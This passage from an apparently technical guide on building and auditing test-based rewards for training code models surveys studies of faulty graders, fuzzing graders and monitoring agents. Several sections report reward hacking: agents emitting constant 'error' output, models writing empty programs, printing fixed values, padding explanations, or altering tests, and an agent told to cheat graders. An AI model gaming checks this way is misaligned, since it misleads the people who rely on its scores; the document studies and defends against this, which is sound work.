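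7. Have a language model compare each test with the instruction, and confirm its objections by running code.

*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the first check in six fresh containers per task, two with the unfinished code and four with the reference solution. Repeating the runs exposes tests whose results vary. *TRON* (2026), a system that generates visual puzzles for training, uses a simpler version in which a known right answer must score 1 and a fixed wrong answer must score 0. Neither check can reveal a test that rejects every correct program except the reference.

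### Programs with known faults

Suppose a designer has three hidden tests and six robustness pairs for `mean_price`, but the draft pairs accept only `ValueError` itself and not its subclasses. The table shows how nine programs do, with the suite's mistakes in bold. To pass the robustness part, a program must pass all six pairs. (The table ignores overflow on enormous prices.)

| Program | Right mean for every permitted list? | Hidden tests | Rejects only forbidden lists, and all of them? | Robustness pairs |
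|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed function | Yes | Pass | Yes | Pass |
| `statistics.mean` plus a check for negative prices | Yes | Pass | Yes | **Fail** |
| Running average with both checks | Yes | Pass | Yes | Pass |
| Midpoint with both checks | No | Fail | Yes | Pass |
| One-line mean with no checks | Yes | Pass | No | Fail |
| Rejects an empty list or a negative first price | Yes | Pass | No | Fail |
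| Both checks, but also rejects prices of 1,000 or more | No | **Pass** | No | **Pass** |
| Always returns 0 | No | Fail | No | Fail |
| Always raises `ValueError` | No | Fail | No | Fail |

| Part of the suite | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | 0 of 5 correct programs | 1 of 4 wrong programs |
| Robustness pairs | 1 of 4 correct programs | 1 of 5 wrong programs |

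The two parts need different repairs, so their errors should be reported separately rather than as a single figure of 3 wrong verdicts out of 18. The robustness pairs should accept `StatisticsError`, the subclass of `ValueError` that `statistics.mean` raises for an empty list. Both parts need a permitted list with a high price, such as `[0, 1500]`.

Checking a test suite against only three correct programs can easily miss that it rejects valid solutions. If a suite wrongly rejects one correct design in five, three randomly chosen designs will all pass 51% of the time, and ten will all pass 11% of the time. Competition problems come with plenty of example programs. *CodeContests+* (2025) sampled up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem and measured how well the tests separated them. For a new task, the designer can ask several models for solutions that follow the instruction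 but avoid the reference solution's approach.

The labels on these programs can be wrong too. When Chambon and colleagues added tests to one problem, the share of solutions labeled correct that passed fell by 7.33 percentage points. Inspection showed that the rejected solutions had real bugs. On two other problems, the added tests were at fault because they used inputs outside the specification. The designer therefore has to check the disputed input before deciding whether to drop the test or relabel the program.

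Programs meant to be wrong can also turn out to be correct. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, took 49 real software tasks and asked a model to write wrong fixes that would still pass each task's tests. The model seemed to succeed on 14 tasks, but on 3 of those, every fix that passed was the correct one. Comparing each program's output with the reference solution's on extra inputs catches these cases.

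Damaging the reference's outputs is another easy way to get wrong answers. Rajan scaled them, shuffled them or replaced them with constants or missing values, which gave 780 wrong results across 40 scientific tasks. The graders for five tasks accepted some of these. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks when the locations of the best results were missing. An AI agent told to cheat had completed four of these five tasks and failed on all four, so damaging outputs and using an agent to attack the grader find different weaknesses.

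### Programs that do nothing useful

Programs that give the same response to every input can score well in real training tasks. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes training a model to work in teams of agents, reports such loopholes in 16 sets of training tasks. In one, agents had to write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. An interpreter that printed "error" every time earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score.

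The paired tests for `mean_price` give such programs nothing, but they aren't immune to guessing. A function that rejected lists at random and otherwise returned the right mean would pass about a quarter of them. *Avalon-M1* recommends a measure called Youden's J, which for an input check is:

J = (share of permitted inputs accepted) + (share of forbidden inputs rejected) − 1

A function that rejects everything scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, one that accepts everything also scores 0, and random guessing averages 0. The function that checks only the first price accepts all six neighbours and rejects four of the six forbidden lists, so it scores 0.67. Pairs are simpler and good enough for a few handwritten tests. J is more useful when a generator produces hundreds of inputs that don't naturally form pairs.

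### How a few bad tests add up

RobustTests' validator let through invalid tests at a rate of about 10%. If each test independently has a 10% chance of being invalid, the probability that all n tests in a suite are valid is 0.9ⁿ. The table gives this probability for three error rates.

| Chance that a test is wrong | 10 tests all sound | 40 tests all sound |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 90% | 67% |
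| 0.25% | 98% | 90% |

In the worst case, every wrong test rejects every correct program. With 40 tests, a 10% error rate and an all-or-nothing reward, correct code could earn the reward on only 1.5% of tasks. If the reward were instead the fraction of tests passed, correct code would score 0.9 on average.

RobustTests improved a model using an all-or-nothing reward and about 40 tests per problem. This could hardly have happened if nearly all its suites had rejected every correct program, so the worst case is too pessimistic. Many of its invalid tests probably expected an answer that most correct programs gave anyway, and others were probably concentrated in a few difficult problems.

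The hidden tests need a stricter check than the robustness tests, because one faulty hidden test can make a correct program fail the gate, while a faulty robustness test takes away only part of its reward. Dividing by the standard deviation can still magnify a small loss in robustness reward.

A test suite's error rate alone doesn't predict how much harm the suite will do. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on decimal arithmetic with deliberately faulty graders. Random errors mostly slowed learning. A grader that rejected correct answers in a common format had the same effect, because the models learned to use another format.

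Accepting wrong answers close to the right one was worse, and made progress level off early. The researchers then halved the accepted range so that it lay entirely above or entirely below the right answer. The grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, yet the models ended up worse, probably because they learned to aim too high or too low. A designer should therefore record what the grader's mistakes have in common as well as how often they occur. For example, a test that always accepts 0 for an empty list is more dangerous than a timeout that occasionally fails a good program.

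### Fuzzing the grader

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to find bugs, and a grader is a program too. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied the idea to graders for arithmetic, tool calls (structured requests to other software) and short Python functions. The method has four steps:

1. Generate answers of known quality, including many kinds of wrong one. For code, these include programs that memorise the visible tests, print the answer without returning it, never finish, or miss an edge case.
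2. Run every answer through the grader under test and through a stricter one.
3. Inspect the wrong answers that the first grader accepts and the second rejects.
4. Add one check at a time, rerun the answers, and then try new variations.

The weaker graders, in which Ray had planted bugs, accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict graders accepted none. In a stepwise comparison for code, the share of wrong programs accepted fell from 55% to 26% when the grader stopped accepting printed text, and to zero when it also ran hidden tests.

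Because the bugs were deliberate, these rates don't indicate how common such bugs are in practice, but they do suggest how easily a search can find them. In 94 of 100 trials, a simple program that picked arithmetic answers at random from a fixed pool needed at most two tries to find a wrong answer that the weak grader rewarded. The main experiment on code included no correct programs, so it couldn't measure whether the strict grader rejected correct ones.

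In Ray's test, the existing tool jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't read any of them. A robustness test can produce a similarly misleading perfect score. If a wrong file name stops the test system from loading any program, every broken version of `mean_price` will fail, whatever its fault, so the log should record why each program failed.

A designer could test the robustness grader for `mean_price` by checking that it rejects a function that prints "ValueError", one that returns a `ValueError` object without raising it, and one that empties the caller's list before raising the right error.

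### Do the tests match the instruction?

Running the tests on known programs can't reveal a mismatch between the tests and the instruction if the programs all share the reference solution's unstated assumptions. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, describes a language model that serves as a judge for this problem. It can open the project's files and run commands, and it checks whether the instruction is clear enough to follow and whether the tests match it.

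The team compared the judge with human labels. Low precision means that it approves bad tasks, and low recall that it rejects good ones.

| Version of the judge | Instruction is clear: precision / recall | Tests match: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Three votes | 95.50% / 92.21% | 73.47% / 76.60% |
| With worked examples | 100% / 85.71% | 78.72% / 78.72% |
| With worked examples and the reference fix | 100% / 83.12% | 75.93% / 87.23% |

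Matching tests to an instruction is clearly the harder job. Even when the judge had the reference fix, about a quarter of its positive verdicts were wrong. It can still improve a large collection of training tasks. After the team used it as a filter, a model did better on two sets of real programming problems and about the same on a third.

Running code can settle many doubtful cases. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models examine each assertion in the tests for SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks from real projects. If either model flagged an assertion as possibly too strict, the models wrote alternative fixes that followed the instruction but differed on the disputed point. The assertion counted as faulty only if it rejected a fix that the models still rated as reasonable.

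By this standard, 55% of 2,001 tasks had tests that rejected correct fixes. The instruction for one task required a warning about an outdated feature but didn't specify the warning's wording. Every attempt in one training group added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the original project's sentence passed, so training would have reinforced those two for their wording.

A task that no attempt solves may have faulty tests, so it deserves inspection before anyone calls it hard. In the sample of original tasks that the researchers used for training, tests rejected correct fixes on 74% of the tasks that the model never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved. Dropping the unsolved tasks isn't enough, because faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves change the model more than unsolved ones do. Adding the missing rule to the instruction is often a better repair. On one task, adding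 one sentence raised the number of passing attempts from zero to seven out of eight.

Judges are less reliable at deciding whether a new test works. Rajan asked a judge whether newly written tests blocked particular wrong fixes. Of the 61 positive verdicts that could be checked by running the code, 30 were wrong, because 14 tests rejected the reference and 16 accepted the wrong fix. Running a new test on both programs takes little compute, so there is not much reason to rely on a judge instead.

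Having people review a small sample of tasks is a sensible check on an automated audit, particularly for missing tests. In a July 2026 audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used benchmark, were broken. Five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and named weak tests as the main problem on 9.4% of the benchmark, while the review led by AI agents did so on 4.1%.

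### Watching how agents get their answers

An agent that can run commands might find a finished solution or alter its tests, and the final program may not show that it did. The Qwen team therefore added a monitor that checks the full record of each attempt, including commands, network requests and edited files. If the record matches a known pattern of cheating, training penalises that part of the attempt. The team regularly samples new attempts, looks for shortcuts the monitor missed, and adds them to the known patterns.

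The table gives the averages over three versions of SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks. The last row is the sum of the first two.

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without a detected hack | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests with a detected hack | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total fell even though honest solutions became much more common, so anyone comparing the two models by test results alone would have picked the worse one. The improvement may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the same kind of monitor both trained and scored the model, and any hack it missed would count as a clean solution.

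*Avalon-M1* found that closing one loophole can also send agents to another. Its team reviewed training records every one to three days and merged 305 fixes during the run. A designer can manage with less monitoring when training only on short functions like `mean_price`, if the model has no network access and cannot reach the tests.

### What to track during training

If the reward stays flat from the start, the cause is usually mechanical. Verma recommends checking whether attempts hit the length limit before they finish, whether the grader can read the answers, and whether rewards within each group differ. Changing the algorithm is worthwhile only after these checks.

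Once the reward starts to rise, it's a poor measure of progress because it comes from the tests being checked. The designer needs a separate evaluation set that never affects training, with the rules written into its instructions. It should include kinds of fault that the training tests leave out, because new inputs of the same kinds would only show that the model hadn't memorised the old ones. If training covers empty lists, negative prices and timeouts, the evaluation might use text in place of numbers, a full disk and a truncated download.

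Five measurements cover most of the ways in which a robustness reward can go wrong:

- **Robustness on unseen kinds of fault.** If this rises along with the training score, the model is probably learning a general habit. If only the training score rises, it is learning the particular faults in the suite, which needs more variety.
- **Rejection of permitted inputs.** An increase means over-rejection. The remedy is to add permitted inputs and to look for tests that demand an error where none is due.
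- **Broad error handlers.** A program can count the handlers that catch every error and don't raise it again. If they become more common while performance on failing dependencies gets worse, the model is probably hiding failures. The suite then needs more tests in which an error must reach the caller.
- **Code length.** Longer programs may contain useful checks. If length grows without any gain on unseen faults, a reviewer should read a sample for redundant ones.
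- **Hidden-test score on separate tasks.** A fall while robustness improves suggests that the robustness reward is harming correctness, through its weight or through faulty tests.

Error handlers and code length are warning signs but shouldn't be part of the reward. The Qwen team found that models building web pages wrote longer and longer code to get higher scores from judges that read it. Code length stayed stable when the judge operated the finished page instead.

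The designer should also check the distribution of scores. If many attempts pass exactly four of the six pairs, they may all be checking only the first price. The designer should count infrastructure failures separately. When the test system crashes and records a zero, training treats the program as bad, so the designer should rerun or discard the attempt. These zeros can also bias training against thorough programs, which may run longer and hit an overloaded server's time limit more often.

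### When to stop or revise the suite

Small drops in a score are often due to chance. With 400 evaluation tasks, one attempt at each and a score near 50%, the standard error is 2.5 points, so a one-point drop could easily be noise. A reasonable policy is to pause training if the hidden-test score or the score on unseen faults falls clearly at two or three evaluations in a row. A sudden rise in confirmed cheating or in the number of permitted inputs rejected justifies pausing at once. After fixing the suite, the designer should resume from a copy of the model saved before the decline, because later copies have learned from the faulty reward.

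Saved copies also make it possible to return to an earlier version if the model gets worse during training. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on the original SWE-Gym tasks, its average score on separate tasks peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% by step 80. When they used audited tasks, the average score at step 80 was 53.0%.

A slow but trusted grader can help even if it runs only occasionally. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect grader once every ten steps and a faulty one the rest of the time. This mostly fixed the early levelling-off, but where the faulty grader had made performance collapse, the perfect grader prevented the collapse only when it ran every second step. For robustness, the trusted grader could be a slow test suite that injects many kinds of failure.

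Any revision to the tests makes old and new training scores hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues added tests to 143 tasks to catch wrong fixes that had been passing, and the training reward on those tasks was about 13 points lower than with the old tests. When they regraded fixes from the earlier runs with the new tests, the reward fell by about as much, so nearly all the difference came from the tests rather than from a worse model. A designer should keep past attempts so that they can be regraded, and run the known programs again after every revision, since a test added to stop cheating can reject legitimate code.

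## What training experiments have found

Searches of the research literature found no experiment that trained two copies of a model on the same tasks, added robustness tests to the reward for only one of them, and compared the programs they wrote. That would be the most direct way to judge a robustness reward. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards on four models, but none of the rewards used rule-breaking inputs. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from experiments with security tests, stronger correctness tests and faulty graders.

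### Security tests as part of the reward

The closest experiment is by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. They used PPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder models on tasks where insecure code is a risk. The reward was a weighted sum of the fraction of ordinary tests passed and a security score of 0 or 1. In one version, the security score came from safety unit tests, which run the program. In another, it came from a detector that searches the source code for ways unchecked input could reach a dangerous operation.

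The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of tasks. Each cell shows the percentage of programs that passed the ordinary tests, the percentage in which the detector found no flaw, and the percentage that met both conditions.

| Reward | SecCodePLT+ (17 kinds of flaw) | SafeSQL (database queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.9 / 39.0 / 11.0 | 64.7 / 88.2 / 58.8 |
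| Ordinary tests only | 78.1 / 34.8 / 28.7 | 87.1 / 5.9 / 3.5 |
| Ordinary tests and safety tests | 63.4 / 47.0 / 31.7 | 84.7 / 89.4 / 76.5 |
| Ordinary tests and detector | 75.6 / 82.9 / 61.6 | 85.9 / 100 / 85.9 |

On SafeSQL, training on ordinary tests alone almost eliminated secure code. Those tests gave safe and unsafe queries the same reward, so training would favour whichever kind was easier to get right. Adding the safety tests reversed this drop and lowered correctness only slightly. On SecCodePLT+, adding them raised the share of secure programs by 12 points but lowered correctness by 15 points, so the share of programs that were both secure and correct rose by only 3 points.

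The gain from safety tests is fairly convincing because it was measured with a separate tool, the detector. The lead from training with the detector is less convincing because the same detector also scored the model. The test sets are also small (164 and 85 tasks), and security tests check for vulnerabilities, not ordinary mistakes such as failing to handle an empty list.

A reward that leaves out correctness is much worse. In early runs that rewarded only code quality, Yao and colleagues found that the model learned to write empty programs or comments, which contain no flaws to detect. Gating the reward on correctness would prevent this. In the main experiments, the harm depended on model size. When the reward covered only maintainability, such as correct type annotations, the smallest model's success rate on programming problems fell from 19.7% to 4.4%, while the 7-billion-parameter model's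 fell only from 59.0% to 56.5%.

*Agnostics* (2025) provides direct evidence that even a small reward for code that runs without an error can teach a model to return normal-looking wrong results. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write Lua programs, giving 1 to a fully correct program and 0.2 to one that finished without an error but produced a wrong answer. Models trained this way solved fewer problems than one trained without the partial credit, and during training the 0.2 component grew faster than the full reward. Many of the programs the researchers inspected ignored the problem and printed a fixed value such as "0".

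### A preregistered comparison of weak and strong tests

Zhang's experiment from July 2026 is the most careful study of whether stronger tests produce a better model. Zhang preregistered it, fixing the main comparison and the criterion for success before collecting the data. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 beginner-level tasks for 400 steps. The reward was based on either the original three or so tests per task or about 105 extra ones. Zhang ran each version with five random seeds and scored every model on 292 other tasks with tests of the extra kind.

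The criterion set in advance was that the weak tests would count as harmless if they lowered the final score by less than 1.5 points. The models trained on the stronger suite finished 0.20 points ahead, with a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound of 0.75, so the weak tests met the criterion. If anything, the scoring should have favoured the models trained on the stronger suite, since it used the same kind of test as their reward. The weak suite's 8.37-point lead in training reward therefore did not reflect better performance.

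The weak suite rewarded 2,821 attempts that failed the extra tests. Zhang examined all of them and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 61%, because the errors cluster on a few tasks. The other attempts failed the extra tests for four main reasons:

- The extra test was itself faulty and rejected correct code.
- The test used an input that the task did not permit, much like demanding a mean for `[-3, 5]` when prices can't be negative.
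- The program followed a different convention from the reference solution, on a point that the task left open.
- The program hit a time or memory limit.

Under an earlier version of the rules for this review, 68.84% of the programs were judged wrong. That share fell as Zhang identified more cases in which the tests, not the programs, were at fault. A stronger test suite can therefore introduce errors.

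### Predicting where weak tests will pay out

Zhang also tested an audit that needs no training. The untrained model writes 16 programs for each task, and the audit runs them on the original and extra tests. A task's leakiness is the share of programs that fail the extra tests among those that pass the original ones. If 10 programs pass the original tests and 3 of those fail the extra ones, the leakiness is 0.3.

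Tasks with higher leakiness later produced more false positives during training. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree exactly, was 0.80, and it hardly changed after Zhang controlled for task difficulty. On the 77 tasks the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded attempts were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false positives.

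The audit works because the errors were there before training. On 9 of the 11 tasks with the most persistent false positives, untrained models produced the typical wrong output at least as often as trained ones, among programs that passed the weak tests but failed the extra ones. Training had many chances to make false positives more common. In 11.9% of the groups with any passing attempt, every passing attempt was a false positive, so false positives received all the positive advantage. Yet their share of rewarded attempts stayed at about 15%. The model also didn't settle on one wrong solution, since all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different on the task that produced the most persistent errors.

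Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models:

| Model | Correlation with the audit | Rewarded false positives confirmed as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.80 | 47.57% |
| deepseek-coder-1.3b | 0.81 | 45.37% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.70 | 62.78% |

The Llama figure comes from a less thorough review, so it isn't good evidence of greater harm. In both replications, the upper bound on the overall harm from the weak suite also stayed below 1.5 points. Training the two replication models for 800 steps did not increase false positives either, although a small increase could easily have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

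### Why other studies found a benefit

Ye, Liu and colleagues did find an improvement from better tests in *Themis*, a 2026 AAAI paper. Their system has a language model write two programs for each competition problem, one that generates inputs and one that checks them against the problem's rules. It then picks about 20 tests that expose wrong solutions written by models of various sizes. The researchers trained four 7-billion-parameter models with these tests and with the original ones. The table gives their average scores on three benchmarks.

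| Model | Before training | Original tests | Themis tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 | 52.7 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.9 | 55.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.6 | 54.9 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 57.2 | 57.9 | 59.4 |

(The paper prints 56.7 for the first model's last score, but the three results average 53.9.) The new tests therefore added between 0.8 and 1.8 points. HardTestGen's tests raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score by 2.5 points, and RobustTests' tests raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score by 2.4. Several things could explain why Zhang saw almost no improvement.

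Zhang's models were the smallest, so model size may explain the difference in results. But the gains in the other studies don't rise steadily with size, and none of the studies compared small and large models on the same tasks.

Task difficulty looks more important. Zhang used beginner-level tasks and the others used competition problems, where weak tests probably let through more serious errors. But no experiment has varied the difficulty while keeping the model fixed, so the effects of difficulty and size are hard to separate.

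**Training length** explains less, at least up to 800 steps. Zhang's longer runs reused the same 250 easy tasks, so longer training might still matter on harder ones.

**Lost training signal** probably contributes too. Weak tests can hold a model back by giving its attempts the same reward, even if they don't teach it any particular bug. When Ye and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 tasks from another dataset, KodCode, the tests were so easy to pass that rewards quickly approached 1 and most advantages vanished. The average score fell from 57.2 to 56.7. Removing easy and thinly tested tasks raised it to 57.7, and adding Themis tests raised it to 58.8. Zhang's weak tests preserved more of the signal. Even on tasks where every passing program in the audit was a false positive, 77% of the groups with a rewarded attempt also had an unrewarded one.

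The gains are probably real, because all four models improved, but their size is uncertain. The Themis data left out problems for which the system couldn't produce tests, so the two runs didn't use exactly the same tasks. The paper also gives no margins of error, and judging by the spread among Zhang's five seeds, a single pair of runs could differ by about a point by chance.

The results suggest that better tests can add a point or two of correctness on hard problems. They don't show whether a model would learn to handle forbidden inputs, because all of these suites aim to test only permitted ones.

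### Random and persistent grader errors

If a grader's mistakes are random, Youden's J is a rough guide to how much they harm training. J is the share of correct programs the grader accepts minus the share of wrong programs it accepts. Learning should go in the right direction as long as J is above zero.

Experiments broadly agree. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, which makes J 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. But models vary greatly in how many reversed rewards they tolerate. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed. In another experiment, reversing the rewards of 10% of individual attempts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

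J is a poorer guide to persistent errors because it averages over many tasks, while the damage from a persistent error depends on whether the model can find it and exploit it repeatedly. In controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, rewarding any answer that began with "Certainly" made accuracy level off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. The model did not learn to use a trigger that was rewarded only half the time.

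Zhang's false positives were persistent, but each affected only one task. Errors in robustness tests could easily affect more, because designers often generate these tests from a shared template. If the template accepts 0 for every empty list, the same wrong habit earns a reward on thousands of tasks, much as the word "Certainly" did. A mistake in one handwritten test is likely to do much less damage, so templates deserve the most careful checking.

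### Measuring what the reward does not

Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to make model-written code more readable, faster or more secure. Only 70 measured any of these qualities besides the one they were trying to improve, including 15 of the 124 studies that trained a model. A method that makes code more secure but slower could therefore easily look like a pure improvement in this literature. The counts don't cover robustness, because Kadam excluded reliability as too hard to measure on single functions.

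Kadam's training experiment also shows why the choice of measure matters. Kadam used GRPO to train two Gemma 4 models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, rewarding programs that passed their tests and triggered no warnings from code analyzers. The trained models' code had about 14 fewer maintainability warnings per thousand lines than single programs from the untrained models. Kadam then compared the best of four programs from each trained model with the best of four from its untrained version, using measures outside the reward. The trained models' code was no simpler and no more secure. A judge model preferred the trained version for one of the two models, and human raters saw no clear difference.

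The measured effect on correctness also depends on the benchmark. On HumanEval+, an old benchmark that may have been in the models' training data, the larger model's score fell from 96.1% to 88.3% after this training. On programming contests held after the model's training data ended, its score was 27.7% before and 28.1% after. ContractEval also measured its loss of correctness on older benchmark tasks, so researchers should check it on new ones.

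An experiment outside programming measured the gap between a reward and its purpose more exactly. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request. They could calculate which facts about the request had decided the outcome, and so score every explanation precisely. One reward checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision. With that reward, the model learned to cite almost everything, for example eight facts when three mattered. Its reward reached 0.940 while the true quality of its explanations fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With an exact reward, quality rose to 0.871 on average.

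The team had predicted the padding by checking the grader beforehand. They measured its selection error, which is how often it scores the worse of two answers higher, counting a tie as half an error, and found 0.208 for the flawed reward. When they repeated the experiment ten times with other models and settings, the size of the damage varied widely, but the direction was always the same.

A designer can calculate the same figure for a robustness grader from programs of known quality. The figure rises whenever the grader gives a good program and a bad one the same score, so the designer could use it to detect both a test that accepts any exception and a suite with no permitted inputs.

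### The missing experiment

A direct test of robustness rewards would need at least four versions of the same training run:

| Version | Reward | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | Hidden tests | Baseline |
| B | Hidden tests plus permitted neighbours | Separates the effect of having more tests |
| C | The tests in B as a gate, with robustness pairs as the second component | Adds rule-breaking inputs |
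| D | Robustness pairs only | Shows which shortcuts the suite allows |

The important comparison is between versions B and C, which differ only in the rule-breaking inputs. Chambon and colleagues used a similar control when they included the speed tests in their correctness-only version. Every version should have the same tasks, number of attempts and prompts, and the prompts should include the input rules. Otherwise version C might do better only because its prompt mentioned the rules.

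Each version also needs several seeds. *RLPF* (2026) added a reward for speed to one for correctness. It compared the reward components using a single seed and acknowledges that the results can't show whether each component was necessary.

People who did not write the training suite should write the evaluation, which would measure:

- correct answers on problems published after the model's training data ended, with the largest acceptable loss fixed in advance;
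- behaviour on new tasks with the kinds of bad input used in training;
- behaviour on kinds of failure that no version trained on, such as a truncated download;
- the share of permitted inputs that programs wrongly reject;
- running time, security and readability, with human raters who don't know which version wrote the code.

Kadam's version C should also be compared with a setup in which the model from version B writes four programs for each task and a set of public robustness tests is used to pick one. If that setup does as well, selecting among programs would be a simpler way to get the same benefit.

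Running the experiment on both beginner and competition tasks, with a small and a large model, would also help explain why Zhang's results differ from the others. A first experiment could be much smaller, with four versions and five seeds each, for a total of 20 runs. Zhang's main comparisons took 30 runs on consumer graphics cards. With an evaluation of the same size, the experiment could reliably detect a change in correctness of about 1.5 points. The effect on bad input should be easier to detect, since just stating the rules in ContractEval's prompts raised rejection rates by more than 20 points.
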